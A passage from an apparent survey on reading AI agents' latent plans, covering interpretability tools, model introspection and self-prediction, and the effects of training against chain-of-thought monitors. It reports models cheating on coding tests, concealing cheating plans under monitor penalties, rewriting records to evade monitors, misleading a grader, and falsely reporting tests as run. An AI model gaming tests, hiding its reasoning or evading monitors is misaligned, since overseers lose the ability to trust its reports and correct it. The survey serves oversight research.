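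Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board, and 59 of them mark where the agent or a box will go and in which direction. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the number of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Certain connections extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

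This is about as complete a reading of a latent plan as anyone has achieved. The game made it easier because the researchers knew what a Sokoban plan has to contain, and the network stored the plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid. An agent that repairs software has no such grid, and nobody has a list of everything its plans might contain.

### Rhymes and articles in language models

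The best-known evidence of latent planning in a language model comes from a study of rhyming. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They found that the model already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When they changed this representation, the model ended the second line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

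Hanna and Ameisen turned this experiment into a definition of a latent plan, which is a representation of a later word that meets two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin." If deleting this representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model was planning forward. But it would have written "is" next even without the representation, so it was not planning backward.

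One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always wrote "a." The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and the models in between improved with size. On a similar task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog."

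Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. They found that features for the planned word, such as "accountant," were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where the model had failed made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when they kept the model's other features fixed, so the "accountant" feature works partly through intermediate steps.

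Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen models did little of it. The largest rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the altered second line, and found that the new rhyme fitted there no better than at the end of the original line. These models apparently write most of the line without preparing for a particular word, then look back for the rhyme near the end. The larger ones sometimes planned a short phrase such as "in the night."

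In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where in the text a model stores its rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, so a study using only probes would have found a plan there in all three. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break in the most effective layer made the model switch to the other rhyme 63 percent of the time. Patching there had almost no effect in the other models, which kept using the last word of the first line, a word visible in the text. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts (95 percent interval, 48 to 78 percent), but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the others is too large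 to be chance.

For comparison, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text. The probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency. So the models they tested probably don't select particular words that far ahead unless the task requires it. A model could still represent a topic or general aim without having selected any words, which this test would not detect.

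### Tools that turn activations into text

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations at placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage.

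Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. When models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals. On another test, in which models followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. They warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

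A correct answer may also reveal nothing beyond what the text already says. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If an agent has just written that it will run the tests, an oracle could report this intention without having found a plan. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word does not appear in the text.

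Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach that needs no questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They train together, and the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

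FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over examples. A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 and the carrot couplet, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. To check this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house." The rest of the line was sometimes odd, so the edit did not produce a fully coherent new plan.

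The method also found something closer to an intention that an overseer would want to know about. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its text.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as references to lines of verse that the model never saw. General themes are more often right than specific details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text, but they have no comparable way to check most claims about what the model is thinking. The training doesn't directly reward truth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training could improve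 the reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful for some kinds of auditing. They reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists active features helps predict a model's behavior. They gave a language model a transcript of another model's conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter what the other model had done. Some predictors had only this information, while others could also use one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that would change and the behavior, but they included an explicit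 statement that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it did.

This result counts against using these tools to find out what a model would do if circumstances changed. The result is weaker evidence about plans, because the test concerned single responses and the transcript often contained enough to make a good guess. The tools did better in experiments where the model had something to hide, as it would if it had a hidden plan.

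### Running the policy forward

An overseer who only wants to know what a policy will do can run it in simulation instead of interpreting its activations. For example, engineers can put a robot's network into a simulator with a map of the town. At the first junction the network chooses a turn, the simulator computes where that leads, and the network chooses again. After ten junctions the engineers have a predicted route, whether or not the network represented one internally.

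If each predicted turn is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n turns are right is

p^n

With p = 0.95 and n = 10, the chance of getting every turn right is about 0.60. At the same accuracy, the chance for a trip of 50 turns is about 8 percent. A 90 percent chance of getting all ten turns right requires an accuracy of about 99 percent on each turn.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the simulator has one roundabout wrong, it will mispredict trips through that roundabout but may predict all the others perfectly. For the same average accuracy per turn, clustered errors leave more trips entirely correct than the formula implies. A customer may also care about only one fact, such as whether the robot will cross the bridge, and the prediction can be right about that even if it gets several turns wrong. If the policy makes some choices at random, the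 engineers can run it 100 times and report that it crossed the bridge in 93 of those runs.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same basic method on language models to establish the correct answers for their test. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 runs. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b," it misread the function in 1 of 30. The researchers could predict the effect of the names without knowing what the model's activations represented.

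Running a policy forward in a simulator predicts its behavior without identifying an intention behind it. Suppose one robot heads for the bridge because it has planned a route, and another because it has learned to turn toward the river. The simulator will show the same route for both. Simulating a day when the bridge is closed may reveal a difference, but the engineers have to think of trying that. If an agent would copy itself elsewhere only after finding a password in a certain file, a thousand simulated runs without the file would not show this behavior.

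A language model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a simulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it suspected a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this suspicion in its text. The measure is rough and does not establish that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, but the result is a reason to make simulations realistic.

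### What each readout costs

| Method | Preparation | Access needed | Check that the system uses what was read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples labeled with later behavior | Activations | Separate interventions |
| Transcoder features | Auxiliary networks for the model's layers | Weights and activations | Interventions on the features |
| Activation oracle | About a million training examples | Activations | Separate interventions |
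| Natural language autoencoder | Two further language models, trained together | Activations | Edit the description and steer |
| Running forward | A simulator or a copy of the environment | Ability to run the policy | Not needed to predict behavior |

Labels for a probe are easy to get when they concern actions. Bush and colleagues took theirs from recordings of 3,000 Sokoban games. Intentions are much harder to label, because a recording of an agent editing a test file doesn't establish what the agent was trying to achieve.

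Causal checks can take little work once researchers have a definite hypothesis. Ma and Rui needed only five pairs of prompts and 20 samples from each to test a given layer and position. But they already knew that a couplet ends in a rhyme and roughly where the model might store it. An overseer looking for an unknown plan would first have to guess what it contained.

The general-purpose tools need less guesswork but more computing. Training an activation oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. The main training stage of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer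 transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computing needed by averaging the activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Averaging made it harder to find a secret word that appeared at a single point, but easier to find a fabrication that ran through a whole passage, provided the stretch was no longer than the passage.

By comparison, reading the planning robot's stored route only requires opening a file. All methods that read activations also require access that developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. A company that rents a closed model can still run the agent on a copy of the company's files and watch what it does, or ask it what it intends to do.

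## Asking a model for its plan when it has written none

Suppose the delivery robot with the trained network can also talk. It has stored no route, but when a customer asks how it will reach her, it answers, "Over the bridge, because the market is crowded on Fridays." The answer takes one question and a second or two of computing. Its reliability depends on how the robot produced it.

The robot may have worked out a route in its activations, in which case its answer could be a readout of that latent plan. It may instead have predicted its own behavior, for example by computing which way its network would turn at each junction. Or it may have told a plausible story that any system with general knowledge of couriers and markets could tell. Psychologists call this confabulation when the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. The final messages in which coding agents reported tests they had never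 run may be examples.

Any of these answers can be correct on an ordinary Friday. But suppose this robot has learned an odd habit of avoiding the bridge at dusk. A readout of its plan or a good prediction would give the detour, but a story based on couriers in general would still include the bridge.

A transformer can in principle read out a plan it has not written down, because later positions in a text can use activations from earlier ones. If the overseer asks in a new conversation, those activations are gone, and the model has to form the plan again, predict its behavior or make something up.

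One way to tell these apart is to ask an outsider the same question. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which draws on philosophy of mind, uses "privileged access" to mean a system's access to its own states that outside observers lack. It describes a language model that correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Later work found that the model's reports followed the style of the text it had just written, and that another model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

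Another test is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Researchers at Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations, and the model sometimes reported the change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds a control in which only the wording of the prompt pushes the model toward the concept. Even then, four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models used in the original study. They also require that an introspective report come from a representation *about* the model's own states, which is more than an overseer needs. If a report changes reliably with the route, she can use it whether or not the robot represents the route as its own.

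### How people explain their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

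Another experiment in the same paper compared people's reports of what had influenced them with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed what effect such details would have. The two groups' answers had correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 for the four ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had one of 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports had correlations of only −0.31 to 0.14 with the true effects. Apparently both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people, and their accuracy depended on whether those beliefs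 were correct.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that such failures come from asking people about things they never attended to, which forces them to guess. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 has to keep intermediate results such as 315 in mind and can report them, while someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from memory and has no steps to report. Practice can remove steps in the same way. They compared an automated skill to a compiled program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available.

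This is similar to the difference between an explicit plan and an amortized policy. The planning robot is like the person multiplying, and the robot with the trained network is like the person adding 3 and 4. The analogy is imperfect because a model may be able to use earlier activations that never appeared in its text.

Ericsson and Simon's advice on questions also applies to models. If an experimenter asks a person, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a yes is weak evidence, because the person can say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted description of X is stronger evidence. An overseer therefore learns more by asking the robot for its route than by asking whether it will cross the bridge.

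### A textbook account of an addition

The researchers who found the planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total at around 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the traced computation did not use it. The model had learned to add by being trained to produce correct continuations, and had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Its training did not require the explanation to match the computation.

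Lindsey, one of the researchers, suggested to Scientific American that people may not really know how they do arithmetic in their heads either. The example concerns one fairly old model and a very short calculation, but it is unusually clear because the researchers could compare the model's explanation with its computation. It also shows that a model can give a correct answer while misdescribing how it got there.

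### Models that describe what training taught them

A model's account of itself is not always copied from human text. In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models could describe habits they had learned from examples alone. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated their three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the training examples showed choices between gambles, such as taking a 50 percent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and the researchers then asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety. In another, they trained the model to write insecure code and asked it how secure its code was.

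The remaining experiment is closest to a plan report. The model learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a certain word, such as "ring," without saying the word or revealing the aim. The researchers later asked it which word it wanted the user to say. Bozoukov and colleagues made only a very small change to one layer of each model. They still classed as self-aware all of the answers about risk, 85 percent of those about code, 66 percent of those for "ring" and 56 percent of those for "spring."

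Adding a single fixed vector to the activations produced about the same rates. This suggests that training may simply push the model toward risk in general, which makes it both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked about itself, without using any information about how it chooses. The vectors for risk and code also had little in common, and those from the risk experiment produced self-aware answers about code only 18 to 22 percent of the time. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this ability unreliable in models not trained to describe themselves.

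Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary clients, such as a Macbeth who was shopping for a condo. Each client gave random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes and chose the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is how much of it the option has. Suppose only two attributes matter, and Macbeth gives floor space a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −30. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 24 = 48. One with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 3 = 45, so Macbeth chooses the first. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each client but never the weights. They estimated the weights each model had learned from its later choices, then asked the model, in separate conversations,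 how heavily it weighed each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half the clients and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

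This second round of training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For new clients and new kinds of choice, where each model used its own idea of what the client would want, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence that training can improve reports beyond the cases it covers. But all the tests involved weighing attributes, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Singh and colleagues note that the models might have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later.

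*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for internal differences between models that reported their preferences accurately and models that did not. The models learned preferences from a decision task, and with enough training some began to report those preferences accurately without being trained to report them. In these models, deciding and reporting shared more internal components than in the models whose reports were inaccurate. The representations of the preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the components that produce the report could perhaps use them. In this limited setting, at least, accurate reports appear to come partly from the process that produces the decisions.

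### Models that predict what they will do

A plan report concerns future actions, so experiments on self-prediction are more directly relevant. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji," the correct answer is "u." The researchers did not let the models write out any reasoning.

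Without training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a second model on the first model's behavior:

self-advantage = accuracy of M1 predicting M1 − accuracy of M2 predicting M1

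Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time, a self-prediction advantage of 16.7 points. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time, an advantage of 12.8 points. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behavior more often than its old behavior (35.4 against 21.7 percent), although they had not retrained it to predict itself.

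Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the word internally and then extracting the letter. This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, since a model can't generate a whole story in a single pass. Predicting a long series of actions is difficult for the same reason. A model can get further by writing the actions out one at a time, but it is then running its policy forward in text, much as engineers do with a simulator, and it has to guess what the environment will do.

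Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own behavior on a question that matters more for safety, whether it would abandon an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

Song and colleagues questioned whether even the positive results show introspection. Models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity explained. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), they also compared models' stated judgments about matters such as grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other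 models' judgments matched them. An advantage that comes from similarity is still useful to an overseer who only wants a forecast, but she could get much the same forecast from a very similar model.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It measured how twelve models behaved on nine evaluations, including ones for giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks, breaking an agent's rules and lying under pressure. Three of the twelve were frontier models tested both with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, the models estimated how often they would behave in a certain way in different situations. In one, for example, they estimated how often they would drop a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. The table gives the average correlation between the estimates and the measured rates.

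| Source of the estimate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

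This closely resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The models had some idea of how AI systems behave, but asking about "you" made their answers more flattering without making them more accurate. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for AI agents in general. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the data can't rule out a small improvement.

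Similar behavior across the models does not fully explain the failure. On the evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have explained much of it. However, the models saw only the opening of these long tasks when they made their estimates, and some of the safest models misbehaved too rarely for their estimates to be scored.

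These results are strong evidence against relying on a model's claim that it would never do something, but weaker evidence against relying on its report of a plan for a task already under way. Blandfort and Pawar point out that no single pass through the network contains a rate across many situations, whereas the pass that produces a particular answer may contain a representation of that answer. A latent plan would also be represented within a pass, so a model might be able to report it even if it can't describe its general tendencies.

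*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some support for this. It found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behavior more than explanations written by outside models, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had an advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, fairly describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

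Forecasts for particular tasks can also be consistently too high or too low. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's forecast was too high on 83 percent of tasks. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The identical medians suggest that the agents relied partly on a general idea of how long such work takes and knew little about their own speed.

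### Training reports where someone can check them

Developers can easily train a model to report its plan when the plan consists of actions they can record. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers cut off the record of an agent's run at some point, add a request to list its next few actions, and train the agent to answer with the actions it actually took. If the talking robot reached its third junction and then went left, straight on, left and over the bridge, the correct answer at that junction is those four moves. Every recorded run supplies many training examples.

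As with the labels for probes, a model's reasons are harder to get than its actions. To train reports about reasons, developers need cases where they independently know the true reasons, as Plunkett and colleagues did because they had chosen the weights. They then have to hope that the training carries over to cases where they don't know them.

The skill of self-report generalizes much further in some experiments than in others. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activation of a particular neuron. The skill transferred to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. Binder and colleagues saw no consistent gains on other tests of self-knowledge. In *Introspection Adapters*, training on a much wider range of behaviors considerably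 improved reports of unfamiliar ones.

Training a model to report its behavior can also make the report out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behavior, and found that the training changed the behavior too. Suppose a model learns to report that it gives in to pushback 30 percent of the time, but the same training lowers the rate to 20 percent. Its report then describes the model as it was before the training. Developers can measure the new rate and train the model to report it, but the behavior may change again.

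Transfer is hardest to establish for the plans that overseers most want to hear about. A model that reports its plans honestly in general and a model that does so only where developers can check would give the same answers in training and in any test that relies on checking. Researchers can build test models with known hidden aims, as Betley and colleagues did with the secret word, and see whether the models report them. Success on many varied cases would make transfer more likely, but it would not establish that models also report aims that arose in training without anyone noticing.

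### When the question creates the plan

A robot with no planned route may choose one because a customer asks which way it will go. Once it has answered "over the bridge," that answer is part of the text it uses to compute its next action. If it then takes the bridge, its report was correct, but perhaps only because the customer asked. Ericsson and Simon warned that people may similarly change how they do a task so they can answer an experimenter's questions.

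*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that text can steer a model in this way. In simple grid worlds, the researchers took the reasoning a model had written for one decision, inserted it before a different one, and made the model act at once. The action followed the inserted reasoning. The effect is probably weaker over longer tasks, since the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often failed to carry out their own plans in order.

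Whether this is a problem depends on why the overseer is asking. If she wants to know what the agent would have done if not asked, she can copy the run at that point, question the copy, and let the original continue without seeing the question. Comparing the two runs also shows how much the question changed the agent's behavior. If she wants something to approve or reject before the agent acts, she may prefer the agent to form a plan and stick to it.

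## How training against the visible plan separates it from behavior

A developer who finds a plan to cheat in an agent's chain of thought will want the next version not to make such plans. The developer could have a monitor read the reasoning during training and reduce the reward whenever a plan to cheat appears. But the monitor scores only the text, not the behavior the developer cares about.

### Two ways to lower a penalty

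With such a monitor, training maximizes

J = E[R(action)] − λ · E[M(text)]

The training objective is J = E[R − λM], where R is the reward for what the agent does, M is the monitor's penalty for what the agent writes, λ is the weight on the penalty, and E is the average over runs. The agent can lower the penalty either by giving up the behavior its text describes or by keeping the behavior and changing the text, and J does not distinguish between the two.

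Suppose a coding agent gets an average reward of 0.3 for honest work, because many of its tasks are too hard, and 1.0 for cheating. Without a monitor, it learns to cheat. The developer then subtracts 0.8 (the value of λM) from the reward whenever the chain of thought states a plan to cheat.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
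| Cheats and states the plan | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without stating the plan, and did not need the text | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Cheats without stating the plan, but needed the text | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the agent can cheat equally well without writing the plan down, it earns 1.0 that way, and training favors unstated cheating. If it needs the text to work out how to cheat, its attempts without the text mostly fail and earn 0.1, so training favors honest work. A larger penalty doesn't change this, because neither honest work nor unstated cheating incurs it.

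Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent already shows occasionally. A common method runs the same task several times and makes the runs that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that, in a group of ten runs, five are honest, four cheat and state the plan, and one cheats without stating it. The average score is 0.33, and only the run that cheats without stating it scores higher. If that run had earned 0.1, the average would have been 0.24, and only the honest runs would have scored above it. Training can't reinforce unstated cheating while the agent still states every plan to cheat, so a penalty on stated plans can work well at first and fail later.

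### Penalizing a coding agent's reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI trained against a model's visible plan. The researchers began with a frontier model, then still in training, that had to add features to existing code so that all of the automated tests passed. During training, the model discovered two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every environment. It could end a run before all the tests had executed, or it could make the tests skip themselves. The researchers afterward found both with a simple text search, which gave them a standard for judging their monitor, a GPT-4o model prompted to look for cheating.

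| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained one of these two tricks. It understates both monitors' accuracy, because they also checked for other kinds of cheating. GPT-4o was much worse at programming than the model it monitored, but that model often wrote explicitly that it intended to get around the tests.

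The penalty experiment used a less advanced agent and tasks with a deliberate weakness. The researchers told the agent not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. A run counted as cheating if the final code passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. In one version of the training, the agent earned its reward by passing the tests. In the other, it also had to avoid triggering a monitor that read only its chain of thought.

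Without the penalty, the agent cheated increasingly often during training, but it wrote down its intention to cheat. Halfway through, the monitor was catching almost every case. With the penalty, the agent solved more tasks honestly throughout training and cheated less. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In the runs where the agent still cheated, a plan report copied from its chain of thought would have left the cheating out.

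Baker and colleagues compared this with using the monitor only after training. They let the unpenalized agent make up to 32 attempts at a task and kept the first that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized agent solved more tasks honestly than the filtered agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalized agent's rate of accepted cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered agent's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the unpenalized agent planned to cheat so often that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 attempts.

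A developer who saw this turning point coming could stop the training in time to keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating. In ordinary training, the developer would see only that the monitor raised fewer alarms, which could mean that the agent had stopped cheating or just stopped writing about it.

Hidden cheating was easy in this experiment because editing a test takes a single decision and the monitor could not see the edit. Baker and colleagues think more complicated cheating may be much harder to carry out without readable reasoning, though they expect models to get better at it.

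*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect on open models in two environments, one of which rewarded only cheating. Linear probes on the activations still caught a large share of the cheating after the monitor that read the text had failed, so the activations still carried information about it, at least in models not trained against the probes.

A model seems better able to evade a monitor with repeated feedback from it than in a single attempt. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports having the model rewrite records of cheating that the company's training monitors reliably caught. After one rewrite, the monitors still caught every kind of cheating often enough to count it as a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the model got about 40 percent of the kinds below that threshold.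 Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it does not train against these monitors. A developer who did train against them would give the model far more than 50 tries.

### Pressure from rewards on the answer

Training can change the chain of thought even when the developer keeps monitors away from it. Suppose a courier's manager forbids her to mention the bridge to customers. Even if he never looks at her notebook, after a few months she may stop mentioning the bridge there too.

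Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, observed this in three settings where they penalized only some property of the model's output. They call the effect feedback spillover and give two causes. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes outputs look safer can make all of the model's text look safer. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that leaves something out tends to lead to an output that leaves it out too.

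The model writes its reasoning before its output, so penalizing the output can also change the reasoning. Suppose a model uses a forbidden shortcut and receives a penalty of 0.5 whenever its output mentions the shortcut. The output mentions it 80 percent of the time when the reasoning does, and 20 percent of the time when the reasoning doesn't. The average penalty is then 0.40 after reasoning that mentions the shortcut and 0.10 after reasoning that doesn't. Training will therefore reinforce reasoning that doesn't mention the shortcut, although nobody scored the reasoning.

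Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. In "mind & face," one model writes the reasoning and another writes the output, so updates that make the output look better do not change the weights that produce the reasoning. In "reward targeting," developers remove the part of the update that reinforces the reasoning because the output looks safe.

In one setting, a small Qwen model could solve puzzles reliably only by reading the answer from the script that checked it. After the researchers penalized mentions of the script in the output, the model kept submitting the right answers, but its chain of thought mentioned reading the script less often. Using the two remedies together prevented this drop and kept the reward high. On an algebra task, they restored most of the missing steps. In the third setting, where the model could get the answer from a hint, the two remedies together preserved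 its mentions of the hint but reduced its training reward nearly to zero. Each remedy alone also lowered the reward.

The models could do without the text that disappeared in these experiments. Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict the evidence that models keep writing what a task requires. But the results do show that a promise to train only on outputs doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

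Baker and colleagues describe other indirect ways that training can separate written reasoning from behavior. If developers fix only the flaws that a chain-of-thought monitor reveals, any cheating that the agent doesn't write about survives to the next round. The researchers had used their own monitor this way and had found no evidence of harm. If users choose between two answers after seeing summaries of the reasoning, their choices reward reasoning that looks good in summary.

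### When a reward on the text does harm

Rewarding the chain of thought doesn't always make it less accurate. A developer can often predict the effect by asking whether a chain of thought could score well and still accurately describe the computation that earns the task reward.

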